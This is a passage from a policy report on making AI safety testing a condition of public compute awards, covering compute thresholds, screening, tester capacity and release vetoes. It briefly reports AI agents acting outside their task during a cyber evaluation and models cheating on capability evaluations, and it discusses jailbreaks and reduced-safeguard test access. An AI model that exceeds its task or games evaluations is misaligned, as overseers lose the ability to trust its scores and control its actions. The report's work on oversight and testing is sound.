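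One compromise is to match the scope to the size of the award. Small awards could require testing only of models trained on the public compute, while awards above, say, a million GPU hours could extend the requirement to the developer's other models. This extension could be limited to models more capable than the one trained on public compute, so that the institute did not have to test every minor product. The programme would have to add up each applicant's awards over a year or two, or applicants would split one large request into several small ones.

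### Training compute as a trigger

Either version needs a rule for picking out the models worth testing. Most frontier AI laws use a training compute threshold. Training compute is linked to ability and easy to measure, and Georgetown University's research centre CSET noted in *Regulating the AI Frontier* that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Belfield added that developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released.

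The AI Act itself sets one compute threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that models above this threshold pose "systemic risk", and their providers must evaluate them and reduce their risks. The Commission's guidelines add a lower, indicative threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. California's duties start at 10²⁶ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra among the models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta's Llama-3 70B just below it.

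Models from a machine like Isambard-AI would rarely reach these lines. The Commission estimates training compute as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed in actual use. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues counted 5,448 chips, each containing an Nvidia H100 processor. In its own example, the Commission took an H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second, or 9.89 × 10¹⁴. At 40 per cent use, thirty days on the whole machine gives:

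5,448 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just over half of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The whole machine would take about 54 days to reach that threshold and about a year and a half to reach 10²⁶. At its advertised peak speed, it would reach 10²⁶ in under eight weeks, but that speed depends on 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise.

No user gets the whole machine for a month. The table applies the same assumptions to the awards that the UK programmes offered in 2026.

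| Use of Isambard-AI | GPU hours | FLOP at 40% use | Share of the 10²⁵ line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Access award | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| Smallest open access award | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10²² | 0.7% |
| Largest Sovereign AI award | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| Largest open access award | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| Whole machine for 30 days | 3.9 million | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 56% |

A testing condition that used the EU's threshold would therefore exempt every model that a developer trained from scratch on a single award. The developer could raise its total by training in 8-bit arithmetic, because the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. But even then, at 40 per cent of the advertised 8-bit speed, the largest award would yield only 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if one developer had all 67 million GPU hours that start-ups requested from Sovereign AI in three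 months, it would fall slightly short of the compute needed for a single training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The models that did exceed the threshold would often be the wrong ones to cover, because the Commission's count includes the compute used to train any existing model that a developer builds on. A student who slightly adapted an open-weight model above 10²⁵ FLOP would have a model over the threshold, while a start-up that spent 1.4 million GPU hours building its own would not.

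The compute thresholds in frontier laws may also move further from what public machines can do. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher EU threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the existing one within months. If an access agreement cited the AI Act's threshold, its coverage would shrink whenever the Commission raised it. Growth in public compute would have the opposite effect. If the UK enlarges its AI Research Resource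 twentyfold by 2030, as planned, a month on all of it could yield about 10²⁶ FLOP.

A programme could instead use the lower threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations, which takes about 70,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI. That would exempt Rapid Access awards and cover the larger awards. But the Commission chose 10²³ because it is the amount of compute typically used to train models with about a billion parameters. Such models are small by current standards, and few are likely to justify weeks of an institute's time.

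Training compute has also become a weaker guide to a model's ability. Caputo (2025) argued that rules based on compute assumed progress would keep coming from ever larger pretraining runs, and that this period was ending. Ball and Ramakrishnan cited o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Such models also improve when users let them compute for longer before answering, which training compute doesn't measure.

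### Capability and intended use

A capability trigger would select models by what they can do. The AI Act already contains one, which classes a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act's compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. A provider can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. However, the test gets harder to meet as the most advanced models improve. A start-up's model trained on a public machine could be as good at hacking as the models that alarmed governments two years earlier, and the test would exempt it because the leading companies had since built more capable ones.

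A condition on public compute would therefore need to specify a fixed level of ability in a particular field, such as completing a set list of hacking tasks. Such a threshold could also cover specialised models. Sastry and colleagues warned that narrow models might have dangerous capabilities despite using little compute. The Commission's definition of a general-purpose model normally leaves out specialised systems, such as weather models, however much compute they use. It would probably also leave out a model built only to design proteins, even though a tester concerned about biological weapons might well want to test it. Covering specialised models matters more on a public machine than at a frontier company, because many users of public machines are scientists.

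Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that if dangerous abilities trigger legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for them. This is a strong objection to a law that relies on developers' own findings. An access agreement can avoid the problem by requiring every sizeable project to run a short set of screening tests, whatever the developer expects to find. UK AISI could also run the tests itself on the same machine, where it already has priority access. Timing is a harder problem. When the programme makes an award, it needs to know which projects might later need the institute's attention, but the models don't exist yet and can't be screened. The size of the award is the best early sign available.

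Officials could also look at intended use. Applicants already describe their projects, so officials would have this information before training without collecting it separately, and could use it to exclude work such as climate modelling. But applicants write the descriptions themselves, and a general-purpose model can do many things they don't mention. A use-based trigger can also cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined a 2025 Texas bill that regulated AI systems involved in important decisions, and found that a small firm might have had to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media. Some risks also don't depend on intended use, since a model that has learned to deceive its users is a problem whether its maker intended it for tutoring or accounting.

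A combined trigger could use the size of the project to decide which models need screening, and the screening results to decide which need a full test:

> If the Recipient uses more than 70,000 GPU hours of the Allocated Compute to train or modify a model, the Institute may run the Screening Tests on that model before release. If the model scores above the published level, the Recipient shall give the Institute access for full testing.

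This clause applies to individual models, but a developer-level version could use the same screening tests for models trained on other machines. The 70,000-hour figure suits models trained from scratch. It may be too high for fine-tuning, since a developer with a good base model could add dangerous abilities in far fewer hours. A separate, lower figure for fine-tuning would affect people who modify large models more, because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission avoided that effect by setting its threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute. The effect is more defensible for a safety test, since larger base models are usually more capable.

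## Whether government institutes could do the testing

Suppose the start-up on Isambard-AI has used 200,000 GPU hours to train its model, and the screening scores mean the model needs a full test. Someone has to run that test before the launch date. UK AISI and CAISI have tested dozens of models, many from large American companies and leading Chinese developers. A testing condition would add models from university groups and small firms, which may never have dealt with a testing institute and may have no staff free to help one.

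### How a test runs

The developer first gives the testers a way to run the model. The testers set it tasks in each risk area they cover, often with tools such as a command line, and repeat each task because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They also attack the safeguards to find out how much effort a user would need to get help with something dangerous. Scores can mislead, so someone has to read the records of what the model did. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, pointed out that this can mean reading hundreds of pages to check whether a model found an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

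The two institutes look for slightly different risks. CAISI focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. UK AISI covers these too, and also studies models that might evade control. A contract that requires only "testing" would therefore cover different risks in the two countries.

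What the testers can find depends heavily on what the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers access to the model, information about it and time to study it.

With black-box access, testers can send queries to the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the reasoning it writes before answering. They can learn more if the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or switches off the filters on queries and answers. Grey-box access also shows testers some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change everything inside the model, which can expose dangerous abilities that ordinary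 queries miss.

Charnock and colleagues combined these kinds of access with different amounts of non-public information to make three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as topics left out of the training data | A minor update, or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how well the safety filters perform | A significant jump in ability |
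| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

If a contract promises only "access", a developer could comply by only letting testers query the model, starting a few days before release. The contract should therefore specify the level of access or list what the developer must provide.

Frontier companies already give the institutes more than ordinary customers get. CAISI has said developers frequently give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI test models without guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its safety-monitoring models, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months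 working with US, UK governments*. That work lasted from May to August and focused on preventing biological misuse.

Charnock and colleagues warned that deeper access makes it easier for someone to leak trade secrets or steal a model. This risk should be easier to manage on a public machine. The start-up's parameters are already on Isambard-AI, so UK AISI could examine them there without taking a copy away. But if the start-up does the last stage of training on rented chips, UK AISI will need either a copy of the finished parameters or remote access to them.

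The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Testers often get much less. Charnock and colleagues noted that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a short test, evaluators mostly have to use existing methods and can find only the more obvious problems. With more time, they can write new tests, repair ones that break and repeat uncertain results. But during a longer test the developer may keep changing the model, so the version on sale is not quite the one the institute examined.

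### What one week produced

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). People could already use the model, so this was not strictly a pre-release test, but it came out before the parameters were due to be available for download.

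The institutes used two tests of hacking ability. One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 real security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is given a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate stages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model best at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, which the strongest models reached in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

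"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes let Kimi K3 try ten times, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. On average it got to step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

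One success in ten attempts is a rough measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent if the attempts were independent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The way Moonshot's model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. They did not report on biological or chemical risks.

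Even so, a week was enough to rank a new model against others in one risk area and to show that its safeguards were weak. But the institutes had already built or chosen the tests and had results from other models to compare with. They would have neither for a start-up's protein-design model.

### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. It had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex (2025). It had been testing for about two years by then, so it tested around 15 models a year. Its staff also do research, award grants and advise ministers, so it could not put all of them on testing.

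The institute's access to frontier models depends partly on Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*, reports that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute, then dropped the request in October 2026. Such a request would be less likely to affect a British start-up's contract for computing time at Bristol.

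CAISI is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gave its allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, and reported that it had no permanent head. IFP counted $15 million for the 2026 financial year by including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimated that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, then added 10 per cent for further overheads and 18 per cent on top for contractors and computing. On those assumptions, CAISI could afford between 22 and 33 people, including support staff.

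Those people have plenty of other work. The administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI seventeen tasks, according to NIST. IFP estimated CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of that work and $84 million for all of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, while a House bill would provide $20 million a year. At a hearing, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said he thought the real need was closer to $100 million. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the same hearing that testers are hard to recruit because private companies pay them more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

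CAISI is small, but it said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That count doesn't show that it works faster than UK AISI, because an evaluation may cover a single risk and several may be of the same model.

It is also hard to tell how thorough these evaluations were, because CAISI has published so few of them. In June 2026 the US senator Ted Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*, wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out four weeks later. By November ABC News was reporting that the centre no longer published its research, which is slightly overstated, because NIST's list of publications also includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. But all the 2026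 assessments of named models on that list concern Chinese models, so a developer considering an American testing condition would have little recent evidence of how CAISI treats companies that cooperate with it.

Other governments could use their own institutes. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, would be the natural tester for models trained on EuroHPC machines. Canada and Australia have smaller institutes that have partnership agreements with UK AISI. All three belong to a ten-member international network that completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If the institutes shared methods, each would not have to design every test itself, but each would still need people to run the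 tests.

An institute can also lose capacity suddenly. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents had acted outside their task during a cyber evaluation, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It tightened its security and resumed most evaluation work by 1 October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A pause like this could have made a start-up with a finished model miss its launch date.

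### Where the queue forms

A rough calculation can show how much work a testing condition would create. None of these inputs is a published figure for testing on a public machine, so they are assumptions:

- The machine hosts 400 projects a year, close to the 414 university projects that Salmon counted on the AI Research Resource.
- One project in ten uses more than 70,000 GPU hours to train or modify a general-purpose model, which gives 40 models to screen.
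- One in four of those scores high enough to need a full test, which gives 10 full tests.
- Screening takes one tester a week. A full test takes ten testers four weeks, or 40 tester-weeks, in line with the EU code's 20 business days.
- Each tester works 44 weeks a year.

The total is then:

(40 × 1) + (10 × 40) = 440 tester-weeks a year

That is the full-time work of ten people. Suppose UK AISI assigns 30 of its technical staff to testing, which gives it 1,320 tester-weeks. If it also spends 40 tester-weeks on each of 15 frontier models, it has 720 left, so the extra work fits. The margin disappears quickly under other assumptions:

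| Case | Full tests | Tester-weeks | Testers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10 | 440 | 10 |
| Full tests last one week instead of four | 10 | 140 | 3 |
| Half of the screened models need a full test | 20 | 840 | 19 |
| No screening, so all 40 models get a full test | 40 | 1,600 | 36 |
| Every project gets a full test | 400 | 16,000 | 364 |

The result depends most on how many models go on to a full test. The number of projects matters much less, because screening takes little work. CAISI would struggle even with the base case, which would need ten testers, or 30 to 45 per cent of the staff its budget seems to allow.

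Annual totals also don't show the worst delays. Projects awarded compute time in the same call tend to start and finish together. Suppose six start-ups complete their models in the same month, and the institute's 30 testers work in three teams of ten. If one team is busy with a frontier company's model, the other two can test the start-ups' models two at a time. The last two start-ups wait eight weeks for testing to start and get their results after twelve. If a second frontier model occupies another team, the last start-up waits twenty weeks for testing to start. The institute would find it hard to put the start-ups first, because the frontier models probably carry more risk and reach more people.

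Developers could wait longer for tests that need specialists. The institute can't move someone who tests models' hacking skills onto a model that designs proteins, and scientists using a public machine might finish several biological models at once. Staggering the compute awards would help, as would asking developers for an expected completion date when they begin training.

A shortage of computing power is unlikely to delay the tests at first. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" use at most a billion tokens, which would cost $5,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. But UK AISI has warned that cheap tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with a billion. Attackers can spend more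 on a valuable target, so a low token limit makes the test less realistic.

Testing looks affordable for the programme as a whole. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a person, ten testers would cost $3.5 million a year. That is about £2.7 million at $1.30 to the pound, or roughly 5 per cent of Isambard-AI's cost per year of its working life. But one full test would cost about £245,000 in staff time, three times the value of a 70,000-hour award, so spending that much makes sense only if screening has found something worrying. For the largest awards, worth about £1.6 million, a full test would add around 15 per cent to the cost.

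### Ways to shorten the queue

UK AISI already chooses what to test. In 2024 it said it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general ability. When it compared open-weight models in 2026, it selected GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates to lead that group in hacking. These rules make sense for following the frontier, but they would exclude almost everything trained on a public machine, so a programme would have to rely on screening tests.

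A screening test can miss a dangerous model, especially if the test is short. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated attack is one in ten, a screening test with three attempts would have a 73 per cent chance of recording no success. The average number of steps completed would give an earlier warning, so the threshold for a full test should count partial progress as well as complete attacks. It should also be low enough that some harmless models get a full test, which takes 40 tester-weeks per model.

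**Automated tests.** UK AISI has published several tools that other testers can use, including its testing framework, Inspect. UK AISI says another tool, optstop, ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved computing on uncertain results. A programme could use such tools to screen models routinely on the public machine, and developers could run the open parts themselves before submitting a model. The institute would have to keep other tasks secret, or developers could train their models to pass.

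In 2026 NIST launched a voluntary testbed that runs models on data their developers haven't seen and scores them all in the same way, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Its first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it can't yet screen for dangerous abilities. Outside companies can also write tests for the institutes. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks and the first from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

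IFP assumed that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates". That seems optimistic for frontier models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network UK AISI had built, in the network's first round of use. Models developed on public compute should usually be weaker than frontier models, so tests that are too easy for frontier models could remain useful for them. The test "The Last Ones" still distinguished Kimi K3 from GLM-5.2 after four other models had solved it.

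Even with automated testing, people will still have to read the records. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, meaning that models sometimes got their scores in ways the task's designers did not intend. Automatic scoring would count some of those cases as successes.

A government institute could keep the tests that need secret information and pass the rest to private evaluators. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposed a body to accredit and fund these evaluators, objecting that safety claims rely entirely on tests by AI companies or by vendors those companies choose. Government evaluations are an exception, but the worry about vendors is sound, because an evaluator that needs repeat business from developers has a reason to be lenient.

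A public compute programme can avoid this conflict fairly easily by paying for the test out of the award and assigning the evaluator itself, so that the developer neither chooses nor pays the tester. This would help most during the rush at the end of a funding call, when the institute's own teams are full. It would not immediately increase the number of skilled people, though, and private evaluators would compete with the institutes to hire them. Private evaluators would also see several developers' secrets, and Charnock and colleagues noted that staff can unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Biological and chemical weapons tests are the hardest to hand over to private evaluators, because government testers can draw on national-security expertise that private firms may not be able to use.

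**Hosting by contractors.** Before testers can examine an open-weight model, someone has to install it on suitable machines and check that it works. Hansen reported for the news site MeriTalk that NIST has looked for companies to do this for CAISI. It wanted them to set up newly released models quickly, handle sudden increases in use and keep none of the test data. Good hosting would have removed one of the limits on the Kimi K3 assessment, but only once Moonshot had released the parameters. It would save time for engineers but not for testers, so it would shorten only a small part of the queue. Using a contractor is riskier for unreleased models, because the contractor would hold a copy of a model that the developer might never intend to publish. In Britain, Isambard-AI itself could be the host.

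If the programme can adopt only one of these measures, triage saves the most work. In the calculation, triage reduces the number of full tests from 40 to 10, whereas outside testers would only spread the same tests over more people.

### Whether a weak test gives false assurance

With so many shortcuts, an institute might miss a dangerous ability and leave everyone more confident than before. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains part of the problem. When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they know only that it failed with the tools, time and computing it had. Even a success is hard to interpret, because an ability that appears in a simulated network may not carry over to a real one.

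Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a one-week test catches half of the dangerous models without ever flagging a safe one. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. A longer test that catches nine in ten dangerous models would reduce it to about 1 per cent. The one-week test does provide information, but it could do more harm than good if a minister who hears "no dangerous abilities found" thinks the risk is close to zero, or if a developer drops precautions that it would otherwise have taken.

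Careful wording of the result can reduce this danger. UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary, listed the tests and the number of attempts, and explained how the simulated network differed from a real one. A certificate marked "passed" would omit these details. An institute could also put the length of the test and the level of access at the top of its report, so that readers don't mistake a test based on five days of queries for one based on a month of access to the model's parameters.

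A weak test is more valuable when it finds something than when it finds nothing, because a demonstrated ability is hard to dispute. One week of testing showed that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping. Most developers on a public machine have no outside tester, so even a short test could be the only chance to discover such problems before release.

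## What a test result can trigger: advice or a veto

Suppose the institute's full test shows that the start-up's model can break into a small company network by itself and that its safeguards don't stop it from trying. If the testing is only for information, the start-up could still release the model immediately, but with a veto, an official could block the release. A contract could also set a consequence milder than a veto, such as a written reply or a month's delay.

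### From private advice to a veto

The table lists seven consequences, from the mildest to the most severe, with one workable arrangement for each.

| Consequence | Who decides | Standard | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The developer | None; the institute reports what it found | None needed, though the developer can correct errors of fact |
| Notice to other agencies | The institute | A finding that another agency may need to act on | Usually none, and the developer may not know |
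| Publication | The institute or a minister | Solid evidence, with no trade secrets or instructions for misuse | A short period to object to the draft |
| Required written reply | The institute asks; the developer decides what to do | A score above a published level | Little to appeal against |
| Fixed delay | The institute; the delay ends automatically | The same score, plus a reason why time would help | A request to a senior official to end it early |
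| Required fixes | The institute names the problem; the developer chooses the fix | A safeguard fails a stated test | A retest by an outside evaluator |
| Release veto | A minister, regulator or court | Likely serious harm that milder steps would not prevent | A court or tribunal, with a deadline |

An agency that receives the institute's report may have powers that the institute lacks. CAISI cannot restrict a model, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls in the same department, can at least try to, as it did in June 2026. A developer that agrees to information-only testing should therefore ask who else will read the report.

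Publishing a test result puts pressure on a developer through its customers and investors, but it can also help attackers choose which model to try. Requiring a written reply is a small burden, and it makes someone senior at the company explain why the launch should go ahead. If the model later causes harm, the reply could become evidence in court, so the company has a reason to take it seriously.

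A fixed delay is most useful when other people can act during it. If a model is good at finding holes in software, for example, a month lets the software's makers repair some of them. Required fixes can make a product worse for ordinary users. The AI company Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its Fable 5 model in June 2026, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new filter flagged harmless coding requests more often.

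Governments also make informal requests. That same month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A government needs no legal standard to make a request, and a company that agrees has nothing to appeal.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposed matching the response to the severity of the finding. A narrow jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) might need only a patch and some monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer could offer it to fewer customers and keep fuller logs. A high-risk ability behind weak safeguards would justify temporary restrictions, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

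Someone would still have to tell a moderate problem from a severe one. Anthropic noted that the industry has no agreed way to grade jailbreaks and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily others could find the technique. A similar scale could determine which test results lead to a letter and which to a delay.

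### Whether anyone should be able to stop a release

A veto matters most when the developer and the testing institute disagree. The developer earns the revenue from a launch, but other people would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model, so ignoring a bad result can make commercial sense. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wanted independent auditors to have the authority to prohibit a release. It also wanted developers to have to prove that their most advanced systems were fit for release.

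Drug regulation offers a precedent for a veto. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, describes how an American company in 1937 tested a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. More than 100 people died, and Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The comparison only partly supports a veto, because chemists in 1937 could find the poison when they looked for it, while nobody has an equally settled test for whether a language model will help someone plan an attack.

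That uncertainty is one reason to make test results advisory only. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described safety standards and the science of AI risk as being at an early stage, and noted a debate over whether Britain should create a frontier regulator soon or wait. Another reason is that a veto requires different skills from testing. Someone has to weigh a company's losses against a risk to the public, hear the company's objections and defend the decision in court, and neither UK AISI nor CAISI does this.

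The other reason is trust. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warned that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to enforcement. A contract weakens this objection because it requires the developer to provide access whether or not it trusts the institute. But some of the most useful help is hard to write into a contract. An engineer can save the testers a week by mentioning that the model behaves oddly with a certain tool, but has no reason to do so if the result might cancel the launch.

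The Atlantic Council article recommended that CAISI do the testing and that BIS be allowed to restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. This division would let the testers concentrate on measurement. It would do less for developers' trust, since a CAISI finding could still put a launch at risk even if BIS issued the order.

### What wrong answers cost

A simple calculation can show when a veto prevents more harm than it causes. In this example, which uses invented figures, 100 models score badly enough in screening to get a full test. The test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Blocking a safe model costs its developer and customers £2 million, and releasing a dangerous one does £20 million of harm on average.

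If 10 of the 100 models are dangerous, the test flags 8 of them, along with 9 safe ones. More than half of the flagged models are therefore harmless. Blocking every flagged model costs:

(9 × £2 million) + (2 × £20 million) = £58 million

The second part is the harm from the two dangerous models that the test missed. Under information-only testing, if developers hold back half of the dangerous models flagged and half of the safe ones, an average of 4.5 safe models stay off the market and 6 dangerous ones are released, at a total cost of £129 million. The table repeats the calculation for a group with only one dangerous model. It also adds a veto that applies only if a second test agrees with the first.

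| Response to a flagged model | Cost if 10 in 100 are dangerous | Cost if 1 in 100 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | £200 million | £20 million |
| Advice, which half of developers follow | £129 million | £21.9 million |
| Veto after one test | £58 million | £23.8 million |
| Veto only if a second test agrees | £73.8 million | £9.2 million |

When only one model in 100 is dangerous, a veto after one test costs more than ignoring the results altogether, because the test flags about twelve safe models for every dangerous one. More generally, let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and *f* the share of safe models that it flags. Let *D* be the harm from a dangerous release and *B* the cost of blocking a safe one. A veto after one test is cheaper than advice when:

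D / B > f(1 − p) / (s × p)

The right-hand side is about 1.1 when 10 per cent of the models are dangerous and 12.4 when 1 per cent are. The assumed harm, ten times the cost of a wrongful block, falls between the two. The share of developers who follow advice doesn't affect this threshold if they respond equally to correct and incorrect flags. But developers know their own models, so they may follow correct flags more often than incorrect ones. If they hold back three-quarters of the dangerous models that the test flags but only a quarter of the safe ones, the thresholds triple to 3.4 and 37.

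A second test clears nine in ten of the wrongly flagged models. That figure holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is more likely if a different team runs the second test with different methods. It also leaves out the harm caused by waiting for the retest. Even so, an appeal that includes a retest would do more to prevent wrongful blocks than one in which a senior official rereads the first report.

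Very large harms outweigh these figures. If a dangerous model did £1 billion of harm, a veto after one test would be better than advice as long as more than about one in 4,000 tested models was dangerous. Nobody can estimate a share that small, so people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can all do this calculation correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

### Approval in advance

*Certified Safe* worked out a full approval scheme, modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeded a large threshold, and would work in four stages:

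1. Before training, the regulator grants a training authorisation. This sets out the details of the model, a timetable, the abilities that the developer expects at each point, and the agreed safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a "certification basis". The regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
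3. After training come the experiments and a check of the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the legal conditions of use, and instructions for keeping the model safe after release.

A programme like the AI Research Resource could copy parts of this with little extra work, for example by using the award letter as the training authorisation. Agreeing the requirements during training would also let the start-up know before the final test what counts as a failure, which Executive Order 14141 never did.

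Writing the list of requirements would be much harder. *Certified Safe* identified five main challenges. Two were specifying comprehensive requirements that a developer can show it has met, and designing reliable experiments for each requirement. The other three were companies using a model internally without approval, a compute threshold that may not filter out safe models, and the burden on American innovation. Of these three, public compute makes only unapproved internal use easier to address, and only while the model stays on the public machine.

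The scheme also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model stays off the market if the experiments are inconclusive. Rasser put the burden on the government. A restriction would lapse unless officials produced an independently validated finding and a written decision by a deadline, so an inconclusive test would leave the model on sale. Because short tests are often inconclusive, where the burden of proof lies would probably determine the outcome in more cases than the wording of the safety standard.

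### The restrictions on Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped a model already on sale, without any of these arrangements in place. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

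Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

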